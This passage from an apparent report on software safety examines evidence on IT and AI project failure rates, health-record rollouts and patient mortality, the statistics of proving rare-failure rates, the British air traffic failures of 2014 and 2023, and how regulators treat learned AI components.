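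The studies also used convenience samples rather than random ones. For the 2022 paper, the researchers approached 367 firms, partly through professional contacts, and 29 agreed to take part. They accepted only firms that formally tracked their costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that such firms probably manage projects better than most, so projects in general may perform worse than those in the sample. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it.

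They also left out terminated projects. Britain's abandoned dispatch software and VA's three failed attempts to replace VistA would not have qualified, so a planner can't use the data to estimate how likely a program is to deliver nothing. Most of the figures come from one research group, which asked other researchers in a 2026 paper to test the findings on their own data.

None of these datasets measures safety. By design, the 2022 paper does not assess whether the finished system met its users' needs. VA's hospital in Spokane could have switched systems exactly on budget and still lost 11,043 orders. McKinsey's article comes a little closer to measuring safety because it reports that large projects delivered 56 percent less value than predicted, but a system that is valuable to its owner can still endanger patients.

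### Surveys of AI projects

A utility that wants to put AI in its control room will find few comparable finished projects. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) acknowledges that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technology. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg (2025) describes a Swedish official who had to budget for dismantling nuclear plants, a task with no real precedent. The official proposed using the overruns of roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a minimum and revising it with experience.

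Later data suggest this was a reasonable starting point. In the 2026 paper, 16 nuclear decommissioning projects ran 34 percent over budget on average, compared with 15 percent for roads and 39 percent for rail. The record of ordinary software projects could serve as a similar starting point for AI, though it may be too pessimistic if AI makes software cheaper to write.

People often quote much higher failure rates for AI, such as the claim that more than 80 percent of AI projects fail. They usually attribute this figure to RAND, an American research organization, but RAND's 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* examines why projects fail. It draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years of experience building AI models. The causes they named included a lack of suitable data and confusion about what problem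 the AI was supposed to solve. ITPro describes how managers without technical knowledge and engineers without business knowledge can end up with a model that differs just enough from what was needed to be useless.

These interviews can explain why projects fail, but RAND did not follow a sample of projects to see how many failed. The 80 percent figure comes from earlier work. RAND's newsletter introduced it with "by some estimates", which doesn't specify what counted as failure. The newsletter also said the rate was twice that of other IT projects, which would put theirs at about 40 percent. There is no reason to think this measures the same thing as the 41 percent of IT projects in the Oxford data that exceeded their budgets, although the figures are close.

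The other famous number, that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots show no return, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report of preliminary findings from MIT's Project NANDA. The researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The Fortune (2025) article that spread the finding instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

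Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, points out that the 95 percent includes companies that never ran a pilot. Of the organizations in the study, 60 percent had investigated custom AI tools, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into successful use. About 25 percent of those that ran pilots therefore succeeded. Success also required a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a tool that broke even, or paid off in its second year, counted as a failure.

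Even the 25 percent figure is doubtful. Wiblin thinks the 5 percent comes from the 52 interviews, which would make it two or three organizations. If it was three, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 16 percent, even if the organizations had been a random sample. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) reports that Wharton professor Kevin Werbach searched the study and found no further support for the 95 percent claim. The study's researchers also had an interest in the result because they were working on AI agent systems, which the study recommends as a solution.

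These percentages aren't comparable to the 18 percent of IT projects that run more than 50 percent over budget. That figure is a share of finished projects, based on cost against budget, while the MIT figure is a share of organizations, most of which had started nothing, and is based on profit. A pilot is also a cheap experiment, and a company may be right to abandon it if the results disappoint. The FAA can't abandon air traffic control, so if a replacement system disappoints, it has to keep the old one running and pay for another attempt.

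## Before-and-after studies of health record rollouts

Thousands of hospitals have switched to electronic records since 2000, and hospitals record every death. Researchers have therefore measured the effect of new software on people more often in health care than in air traffic control or power grids. The first results seemed to contradict each other.

### Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford

In late 2002 a children's hospital in Pittsburgh introduced computerized order entry, in which doctors enter orders for drugs and tests on a computer instead of writing or speaking them. The software came from Cerner, which later sold VA its system, and the whole hospital switched within six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) tested whether the software reduced deaths among children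 transferred from other hospitals, and found that their death rate more than doubled after the switch. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children transferred after the switch would have died, but 36 did.

*Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) found no such rise in a children's intensive care unit in Seattle. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found a fall in deaths at Stanford's children's hospital. *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients*, by Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues, cites those figures and adds a fourth result, from an emergency department in Minneapolis.

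| City | Patients | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% of 1,394 (13 months) | 6.57% of 548 (5 months) |
| Seattle | Children in intensive care | 4.22% (13 months) | 3.46% (13 months) |
| Stanford | All children admitted | 80,063 patients | 17,432 patients; adjusted monthly rate 20% lower |
| Minneapolis | Critically ill emergency patients | 10.32% of 2,974 (1 year) | 10.31% of 2,969 (1 year) |

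Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between Pittsburgh and Seattle. After adjusting for other influences on a child's risk, Han and colleagues estimated that the odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) in Pittsburgh were 3.28 times as high after the switch as before. The 95 percent confidence interval for this odds ratio was 1.94 to 5.55. Seattle's transferred children are the closest comparison. Their death rate fell from 9.6 percent (12 of 125) to 6.29 percent (10 of 159). A rough confidence interval for Seattle's odds ratio runs from 0.3 to 1.5, entirely below Pittsburgh's.

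A more likely explanation is that Pittsburgh changed much more than its software. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter about the study, lists other changes made at the same time. Staff could no longer send orders until a child had arrived and been registered. The hospital moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, and doctors were farther from nurses while entering orders. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) reports that doctors also spent more time entering orders, which left less time for patients. Any of these delays could matter to a critically ill child who needs drugs within minutes.

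Minneapolis had a similar problem at first. Nobody could enter orders until the patient was in the room and registered, which took three to five minutes, and doctors sometimes waited for the results of tests that nobody had ordered. But the hospital still allowed spoken orders for urgent lifesaving drugs, which may be one reason deaths did not rise. It later began registering patients before they arrived, so that doctors could place an estimated 75 percent of orders in advance. However, the share of patients who went home from the hospital, instead of to a nursing home or rehabilitation center, fell from 66.8 to 64.3 percent. The patients treated before and after the rollout also differed in age and initial blood pressure, so the software may not be responsible.

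In *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006), seven specialists reviewed the Pittsburgh and Seattle results and called them "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable". They thought the outcome often depended more on the organization than on the technology. Del Beccaro and colleagues attributed Seattle's result to careful design and support, though they were judging their own hospital.

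The Pittsburgh study has weaknesses too. It compared the 13 months before the switch, which covered every season, with the five months after it, which included a winter. Some critics argued that five months was too short for doctors to get used to the new routine. That might mean the danger was temporary, but it would not change the number of deaths in those months.

### Comparisons with other hospitals

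*Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* (2025) shows how a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. It evaluated a warning about drugs that can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The warning made no significant difference to the rhythm problem, yet the odds of dying in the hospital were 43 percent higher after its introduction. The warning probably did not cause this increase, since it had no measurable effect on the problem it targeted. The groups also differed greatly in size, with 477 patient encounters involving the antibiotic azithromycin before the change and 14,951 after it, so they may well have differed in ways the adjustments missed.

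Existing trends can also make software look good. *Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) used records of 718,000 patients in English hospital groups to study screening tools for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The odds of dying were 5 to 12 percent lower after the tools were introduced. Once the researchers adjusted for existing trends, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced the tools.

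Researchers can remove some of these influences by comparing hospitals that switch with others that don't:

effect = (change at hospitals that switched) − (change at hospitals that did not)

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the software. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) applied it to older Americans covered by Medicare. They compared 17 hospitals that adopted the software with 399 others in the same regions during the 90 days before and after each go-live.

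At the 17 hospitals, deaths within 30 days of admission rose from 6.74 to 7.15 percent, and safety events such as hospital-acquired injuries rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per 1,000 admissions. Readmissions fell from 19.9 to 19.0 percent. None of these changes was statistically significant relative to the other hospitals.

This study would clearly have shown a disaster on Pittsburgh's scale, but it might have missed a small increase in deaths. The unadjusted figures for the 17 hospitals are compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 0.8 percentage points. The study also excluded staggered rollouts, as NEJM Journal Watch notes, so every hospital in it switched to its new system on a single day. It is therefore good evidence that an abrupt switch need not be disastrous, but it can't show whether a gradual one is safer.

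*Association between Electronic Health Record Implementations and Hospital-Acquired Conditions in Pediatric Hospitals* looked for six kinds of harm, including infections, falls and drug injuries, at 27 children's hospitals that switched record systems between 2012 and 2022. It found no significant increase in any of them. But it had no control group and little power to detect a change in drug injuries, the harm that ordering software is most likely to affect. At the 21 hospitals with usable data, the average rate of drug injuries was 0.05 per 1,000 patient-days both before and around go-live, then 0.11 from the third month onward. With so few hospitals, this doubling could be due to chance, or it could reflect better detection by the new software.

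Pittsburgh was introducing computerized ordering for the first time, but most hospitals today are replacing one electronic system with another, as VA is. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of such replacements, describes a large academic health system where reports of medication safety problems among children rose fivefold, then returned to normal within three months. Staff may have reported more problems partly because they were watching the new system more closely. At Weill Cornell in New York, prescribing errors were highest before the switch and fell over the next two years, while staff kept refining the software.

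### Effects over several years

*Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) followed American hospitals from 2008 to 2013. According to The John A. Hartford Foundation's *Health Affairs*, the data covered 3,249 hospitals and patients aged 65 or over with 15 common conditions. The researchers counted each hospital's EHR functions rather than recording only whether it had an EHR, because most hospitals add functions gradually.

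At the start, each function a hospital already had was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. That gap then shrank by 0.09 points a year. If the trend was steady, the disadvantage would have disappeared after:

0.11 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 1.2 years

Each function a hospital added during the study was associated with a further reduction of 0.21 points a year. Healthcare Dive gives a larger figure, 0.26 points, for small hospitals.

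The 0.11-point difference comes from comparing hospitals, not from measurements around go-live, so it doesn't establish that new software increases deaths at first and reduces them later. Early adopters may have treated sicker patients, and hospitals that could afford to keep adding functions may also have been improving in other ways. The results are still a reason not to judge a system by its first 90 days.

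Other research suggests a modest benefit. *Effect of electronic records on mortality* (Bogale, Derseh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 studies and pooled 42 of them, which gave an odds ratio of 0.94, or odds of death about 6 percent lower with electronic records. Only two of the 54, the Pittsburgh study and a randomized trial of an alert about kidney injury, found higher mortality. The pooled number is hard to interpret because it combines single alerts with whole record systems, and most of the studies were observational.

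The effect on medication errors seems much larger. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies of adults and found that hospitals with computerized ordering had about half as many medication errors and preventable drug injuries as those using paper. Most medication errors don't kill anyone, so halving them would change the overall death rate only slightly.

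In *Costs of Technological Frictions*, Dix, Moran and Nguyen (2024) measured the benefits of integration by studying pairs of American hospitals that began using the same vendor's software because one of them switched. Among patients whom one hospital referred to the other, hospital admissions within 60 days fell by 11.3 percent. The hospitals also sent more patients to each other, which may have changed the mix of patients, but the result held after the researchers controlled for patients' characteristics. This supports VA's original reason for buying the same software as the military, though the benefit depends on both sides being able to use the shared data.

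### Testing installed systems with dangerous orders

Death rates reveal problems only after patients have died, but since 2009 American hospitals have been able to test their ordering software without risk to patients, using a tool run by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that promotes hospital safety. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the test. A hospital enters fictitious patients into its real system, with their allergies, diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs that would endanger these patients and records whether the software warns about or blocks each order. Almost all these dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes some harmless orders, and a hospital is disqualified if its system flags too many of them.

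The average hospital's system caught 53.9 percent of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6 percent in 2018. In 2018 it caught 98.4 percent of orders for drugs to which the patient was allergic, but only 33.2 percent of orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis. The test was voluntary, and the hospitals that took it were probably more interested in safety than most, so the national average may have been lower.

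The choice of vendor explained only 9.9 percent of the variation in scores. For each of the leading vendors, at least one hospital using its software got a perfect score.

Medi-Span is a database of drug-safety rules that many hospitals connect to their records software. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) examined why its performance could vary so much. They tested it with every warning switched on and compared its score with those of hospitals using it in 2018.

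| Type of dangerous order | Caught by the product as designed | Caught by the average hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Drug the patient is allergic to | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Clash between two drugs | 100% | 78.0% |
| Unsafe for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsafe at the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Given by the wrong route | 50% | 95.3% |
| All types tested | 94% | 65.7% |

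Individual hospitals scored from 24.2 to 100 percent overall. The gap remained in more recent tests. In 2024, one group of 16 hospitals that used the same records vendor and drug database scored from 26 to 89 percent.

Two of the researchers work for Medi-Span's owner, which has an interest in blaming the hospitals' settings. But hospitals with the same products scored very differently, which supports their explanation. Hospitals also have a good reason to switch some warnings off, because doctors who see too many start ignoring them. The test measures whether a warning appears, not whether anyone follows it, so a hospital could raise its score by turning on more warnings while making its staff less attentive to them.

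Hospitals did better than the product at catching drugs given by the wrong route, partly because some had removed the dangerous choices from the ordering menu. Vincristine, a cancer drug, can be injected into a vein but must never be injected into the spine, so some hospitals let doctors order it only for injection into a vein, which protects patients without adding another warning.

Co and colleagues expect AI tools that advise on drug orders to vary even more between hospitals, because their performance also depends on local data and can drift as those data change. They did not test this prediction, but they recommend testing such tools in each hospital at least once a year. Their results support this recommendation, since a buyer who relied on the 94 percent score would have badly misjudged what the average hospital got.

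### Why inquiries find harm that averages miss

By August 2025, the VA had counted 4,601 cases of harm linked to its new record system, although it disputes most of them. Barnett and colleagues found no significant harm at 17 other hospitals. Both findings could be right even if the systems were equally safe.

If a software fault killed one patient in every 2,000, it would add about 13 deaths to the roughly 1,890 from all causes among the 26,453 patients admitted to the 17 hospitals after go-live. Chance could easily move that total by 40 in either direction, so the study would almost certainly miss the fault, though an investigator could find it by tracing a lost order to a patient's death.

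Averages also measure only net benefit or harm. If new software prevents 20 deaths and causes 15, the death rate improves, but an inquiry will still find the 15 deaths it caused. Inquiries seldom find the 20 it prevented, because people don't file reports about errors that never occurred.

A new record system can harm patients even at hospitals that do not use it. VA's medication fault sent incorrect drug data from sites with the new system to hospitals that still used the old one. A study like Barnett's would use those hospitals as the control group, so any injuries there would make the new system look safer.

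A study's findings also depend on which outcomes it measures. Donovan Smith and Butler, in *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*, describe an internal VA study from 2024 that did find a "large negative impact" on average. Patients at the six hospital networks with the new system waited longer, and primary care visits fell by 30 to 40 percent and had not recovered. VA's spokesman replied that, under a formula based on work and expenses, five of the six were more productive by September 2025 than in 2019. A study of deaths alone could have missed both the longer waits and any later recovery.

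### Air traffic and power grids

No comparable body of research appears to exist for air traffic or grid software. Midair collisions and regional blackouts are too rare to compare before and after an upgrade, and the FAA has only 20 mainland en route centers, while Lin's data cover thousands of hospitals. NERC counts control-room outages, but the published totals don't include a comparison of utilities that changed their software with those that did not.

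Researchers could use more frequent events instead, such as aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow, or minutes without a working state estimator. ERAM went live at different centers over several years, so researchers could in principle compare centers that had switched with those still using Host. Differences in traffic and weather would make this difficult, and with so few centers, they probably couldn't detect a small change in safety.

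Leapfrog's method might be easier to copy. An independent body could send the same simulated failures to a copy of each utility's installed software and count how many produced an alarm. This test could reveal alarms that a utility had switched off or set up badly, but it would probably not have caught FirstEnergy's alarm fault, which depended on rare timing.

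## What testing can prove about rare failures

GE's alarm software had run for more than three million hours before anyone discovered the fault that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. Testers rarely find faults that seldom appear, and proving that none remain is even harder. Simple arithmetic shows how much harder, and helps explain why verification took so much effort in these programs.

### Counting hours without a failure

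Suppose a piece of software fails at random, on average r times an hour, where r is very small. Its chance of getting through one hour is about 1 − r, so its chance of getting through T hours is:

(1 − r)^T ≈ e^(−rT)

Now suppose it has run for T hours without failing. The higher r is, the less likely that record would have been. The value of r that gives the record only a 5 percent chance is called the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

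e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

To show that software fails less than once in 100,000 hours, testers need about 300,000 hours without a failure. The last column of the table below assumes that the same software runs at all 22 of the FAA's en route centers.

| Claim: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | On one system | On 22 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 6 days |
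| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 8 weeks |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 19 months |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 15,600 years |

Short tests prove very little about rare failures. IBM's workstation software for the Advanced Automation System ran for 49 hours in its stability test. Even with no failures, a run of that length could show only that the software would fail less than about once every 16 hours. ERCOT's 168-hour run in Texas could show, at best, that its system would fail less than once every 56 hours.

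The target in the last row comes from civil aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it is less extreme than it sounds. If a critical system met it exactly, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. They also cite the Advanced Automation System's limit of about three seconds of downtime a year. If each outage lasted a minute, that limit would allow one outage in 20 years, and demonstrating that rate would take 60 failure-free years.

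In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure on a single system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

All these figures depend on assumptions that are hard to meet:

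- Every hour has to come from the same version of the software.
- The sites have to be independent. If all 22 centers have a quiet night, they mostly repeat the same easy test.
- The inputs have to resemble those in real use, including the rare ones.
- Someone has to notice every failure. The VA's new record system sent out wrong drug numbers for 29 months before anyone noticed, and until then those months would have counted as failure-free.

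The table is too pessimistic for some software. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Fast tests can help. If a program receives only one input a day in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years shrinks to about 16 months. But the testers also need to know the right answer to every test, and tests at that speed save no time for a program that handles ten inputs a second in real use.

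### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually test software, fix what fails and test it again. Reliability improves quickly at first and then more slowly, because the faults that appear most often are found and fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system in which the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

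A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix could make the software worse by any amount. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours therefore goes back to zero after every change, although engineers rarely believe that a small fix makes all earlier evidence worthless. The software has to be tested again, and in a large program with thousands of open problem reports, retesting can take more work than writing the fixes.

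Two failures of British air traffic software show how these assumptions break down in practice. In both cases, the software had run for a long time without failing, until conditions it had not handled before caused it to fail.

### December 2014: 153 roles and a limit of 151

On the afternoon of December 12, 2014, a server that sends flight data to controllers shut down at the Swanwick center of NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider. Its backup shut down immediately afterward. *NATS System Failure 12 December 2014* (Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) traced the failure to a wrong limit in the code.

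The server keeps a table of the controller and supervisor roles in use. The table should have allowed 193 roles, but one part of the program used the civilian limit of 151. On December 11, NATS added some military roles, and the total reached 153 for the first time. Nothing happened until a controller pressed the wrong button and put a workstation into "watching mode", which displays a copy of another workstation's data. To do this, the server had to build a new table of all 153 roles, which exceeded the limit of 151 and caused an error.

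The designers had made the server shut down after such an error, because controllers might otherwise see the wrong data. The backup then took over. The workstation sent its last commands again, as it would after a hardware fault, and the backup shut down after the same error.

The software went into service in 2002 with a fault that had been in the code by 1998, and possibly by 1994. Controllers entered watching mode by accident a few times a week, with no ill effects. About 12 years without losing both servers would normally support a claim that such failures happen less than once every four years. But those years provided no evidence about this fault, because the software had never run with so many roles in live use.

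Earlier tests had also stayed below the limit. A table of seven roles was enough to meet the standard for testing that part of the code. The 1999 acceptance tests used more than 130 roles but fewer than 151, and the test team's usual setup had 146. Walmsley and colleagues estimated that trying every combination of workstation modes, at one second each, would take about 100 years. If anything, this is far too low, because each workstation has five modes. Just 14 workstations have 5^14, or about 6 billion, combinations, which would take nearly 200 years to test.

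NATS had decided in 1998 that it did not need watching mode, but it left the code in place and told controllers not to use it. Correcting the limit took days, while removing the mode would probably have taken several person-years. The mode took up only 2,000 to 3,000 of the system's more than 2 million lines, but its code was spread across many parts of the system, which engineers would have had to inspect and test again.

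Controllers got the server back after about an hour and kept aircraft safely apart throughout. NATS estimated that the failure affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers. That evening, managers heard that 142 roles were active, safely below the limit. An hour later they learned that the number was still 153, so pressing another wrong button could have stopped the restarted system. They immediately ordered the removal of seven roles.

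Walmsley and colleagues judged NATS's methods thorough. NATS had helped set up the enquiry and supplied its secretariat, so their praise calls for some caution. But the enquiry's figures suggest that the software was good. In code written or changed for the latest five versions, users had found about two faults per 10,000 lines. If the rest of the system was similar, it would have contained about 400 faults.

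### August 2023: two places called DVL

On August 28, 2023, a single valid flight plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, stopped the software that NATS uses to process all flight plans. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned an independent panel, which reconstructed the failure in the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

A flight plan lists waypoints, the named points along the route. Before the plan reached NATS, a European system had added more of them, as it normally does. NATS's software then had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace. It found the entry point, then searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates, which were not in that plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France, and the letters DVL did appear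 in the original plan.

In the original plan, however, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain, so the software had found an exit that came before the entry. It treated the plan as corrupt and disconnected itself to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup received the same plan and did the same, and both were down within about 20 seconds.

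Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system normally handled about 800 in a busy hour. Engineers kept restarting the software, but each time they reconnected it, a queue in another system sent it the same plan again. More than four hours passed before they called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed almost six hours after the failure. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

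NATS and the supplier argued that they could not reasonably have found the problem in advance, because the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without the problem occurring. Those plans covered five years, according to British Aviation Group's *NATS report into air traffic control incident details root cause*. By the same arithmetic used for hours, a clean record of 15 million plans supports a claim of less than one failure in 5 million, or about one every 20 months at that volume of traffic.

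In July 2024 the panel added new information from NATS. The software's original 2018 version had a check that would have sent the problem flight plan to staff and continued processing the others. In 2021 the supplier substantially rewrote the software for a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check, which NATS had not known existed.

The software that failed had therefore been in service for at most 32 months, not five years. Running that long without a failure supports only the claim that the software fails no more than about once every 11 months. The CAA did not audit the 2021 change because it considered a significant safety risk unlikely.

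The failure was also easier to prevent than the 15 million plans suggest. NATS's design document required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names. The programmers left out the necessary logic, and neither company's checks caught the omission. A test of that requirement would have been more useful than processing millions of ordinary flight plans.

### Different software, and proofs

Like FirstEnergy's backup alarm server, both British backups ran the same program as the main system, so they protected mainly against broken hardware.

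An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same job. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. If each is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two fail on a given run is:

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

At one run a second, that is about a one in 100 million chance of failure each hour if the errors are independent. If they are not, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. To find out how often the programs fail together, testers would again have to wait for something very rare.

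In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Duplicate waypoint names may be an example, since the supplier said handling them was more complex to program than it had expected. Experiments suggest that using different versions improves reliability, but by much less than a calculation that assumes independence implies.

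NATS already uses different software in the backups for its most critical systems, such as radar and radio. It said the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans was the cost of developing and checking a second program. Setting the problem plan aside and continuing with the rest would have been a cheaper safeguard. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty, so shutting down was safest. But the panel thought the design should have isolated the plan, and the 2018 version shows that this was possible.

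Engineers can also avoid some of the waiting by proving mathematically that a program meets its formal specification. Such a proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of. Walmsley and colleagues thought that modern tools for analyzing code might have found the 2014 fault. AI can now write computer-checked proofs, which should make this approach cheaper. But a proof shows only that the program meets the specification, so if the specification leaves out a real situation, such as two places with the same code, the proof may not cover it.

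### What changes with AI

A learned component is software whose behavior comes from training on data instead of rules that programmers wrote. Most modern AI works this way. The arithmetic of testing is the same as for ordinary software, but the other evidence engineers rely on is harder to get.

Learned components are hard to test partly because nobody can fully specify what they should do. If engineers could write down exactly how to recognize a failing transformer from its sound, they might not need to train a model. Slides from the FAA (2024) also describe the difficulty of tracing a requirement to a particular part of a learned model, or a part of the model to its output. NATS's engineers found one wrong limit among 2 million lines of code within hours because they could use their logs to locate the right part. When a large neural network, a common kind of learned model, makes a mistake,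 there is usually no single line to correct.

Learned components can also fail on inputs unlike their training data, even ones a person would find easy. Ordinary software can fail on unexpected inputs too, as it did with the 153 roles, but engineers could read that code afterwards and see the exact limit. With a learned model, they may have to search for the limits by experiment.

Frequent updates also limit how much use each version gets before it is replaced. If all 22 en route centers used the same model and the supplier replaced it every month, each version would accumulate about 16,000 hours of use. If nothing failed in that time, the record would support a claim of less than one failure in about 5,400 hours at each center, or one every ten days nationwide. The old model's record may not apply to the new one, even if the supplier can reasonably argue that the new model closely resembles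 it. NATS's 2021 rewrite did most of the same work as its predecessor but dropped the one check it would later need.

### Limits, guards and monitoring

Engineers have several replies to these difficulties, and none of them requires proving that a model almost never fails.

They can restrict the conditions in which the model operates. A model that suggests how to route power might run only when the grid is in a tested configuration, with ordinary software taking over otherwise. This makes it easier to meet the assumption that test inputs are realistic. But something has to detect when conditions move outside the limits, and staff have to respect those limits. If NATS had treated the number of roles it had tested as a limit, it would have had to run new tests before adding the military controllers.

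They can also put simple, conventional software around the model to block dangerous outputs. Suppose a model makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 hours, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of those. A dangerous recommendation then gets through once in a million hours:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Testing the combination to that standard would take 3 million failure-free hours. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the model and 3,000 dangerous recommendations for the guard to catch.

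The shortcut works only if the test recommendations resemble the model's real mistakes. A guard can easily reject a drug dose ten times too high, but it may pass a normal dose of the wrong drug. What happens after a guard finds a problem also matters. In the 2023 failure, the check on the flight plan worked, but it stopped every other plan as well.

Finally, operators can monitor the model in use. This gives them far more realistic data than any laboratory test and can show performance getting worse as conditions change. But monitoring can measure rare failures only after some have happened. It therefore suits closed-loop AI less well than advisory AI, where a person or a guard can still catch a mistake. Someone also has to determine what the right answer was, which may be difficult when controllers or doctors rejected the advice.

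### How regulators treat learned components

European and American regulators have largely adopted these replies, but as of late 2026 much of their aviation work consists of proposals and case-by-case decisions.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by how much people are involved. At Level 1, AI helps a person get information or make a decision. At Level 2, it takes some actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) asked for evidence that a system works safely within stated operating conditions, and for monitoring after it enters service. The amount of evidence and monitoring should depend on the risk. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. EASA also warned that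 putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, an industry news site, they cover Levels 1 and 2 but leave generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, for later. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA did not include that proposal in its September account of recent work. Its June draft guidance, open for comment until August 12, did extend to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

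In the US, the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI in aircraft distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays the same in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The distinction affects the arithmetic because only learned AI can build up failure-free hours.

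The FAA warned that a learning system might adapt in ways that make it less safe, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. Such a system may need new regulations requiring continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

The FAA prefers to start with particular uses and build up from them, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. This lets it approve simple uses without waiting for a complete set of rules, but leaves applicants less sure what evidence they will need. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), based on research that ended in 2024, still described uncertainty about how to certify AI confidently.

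The FAA also runs air traffic control itself, so the rules for aircraft makers do not settle how it should approve AI for its own controllers. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing practices do not cover how a model learns from data. In August 2026 its parent department issued the *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which sets high-level rules for the department's internal use of AI throughout a system's life.

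The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for updates. The agency regulates software that counts as a medical device, which excludes much hospital administrative software and some tools that give doctors advice they can check for themselves. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to seek approval for certain changes in advance. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes, the tests for each one, and the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

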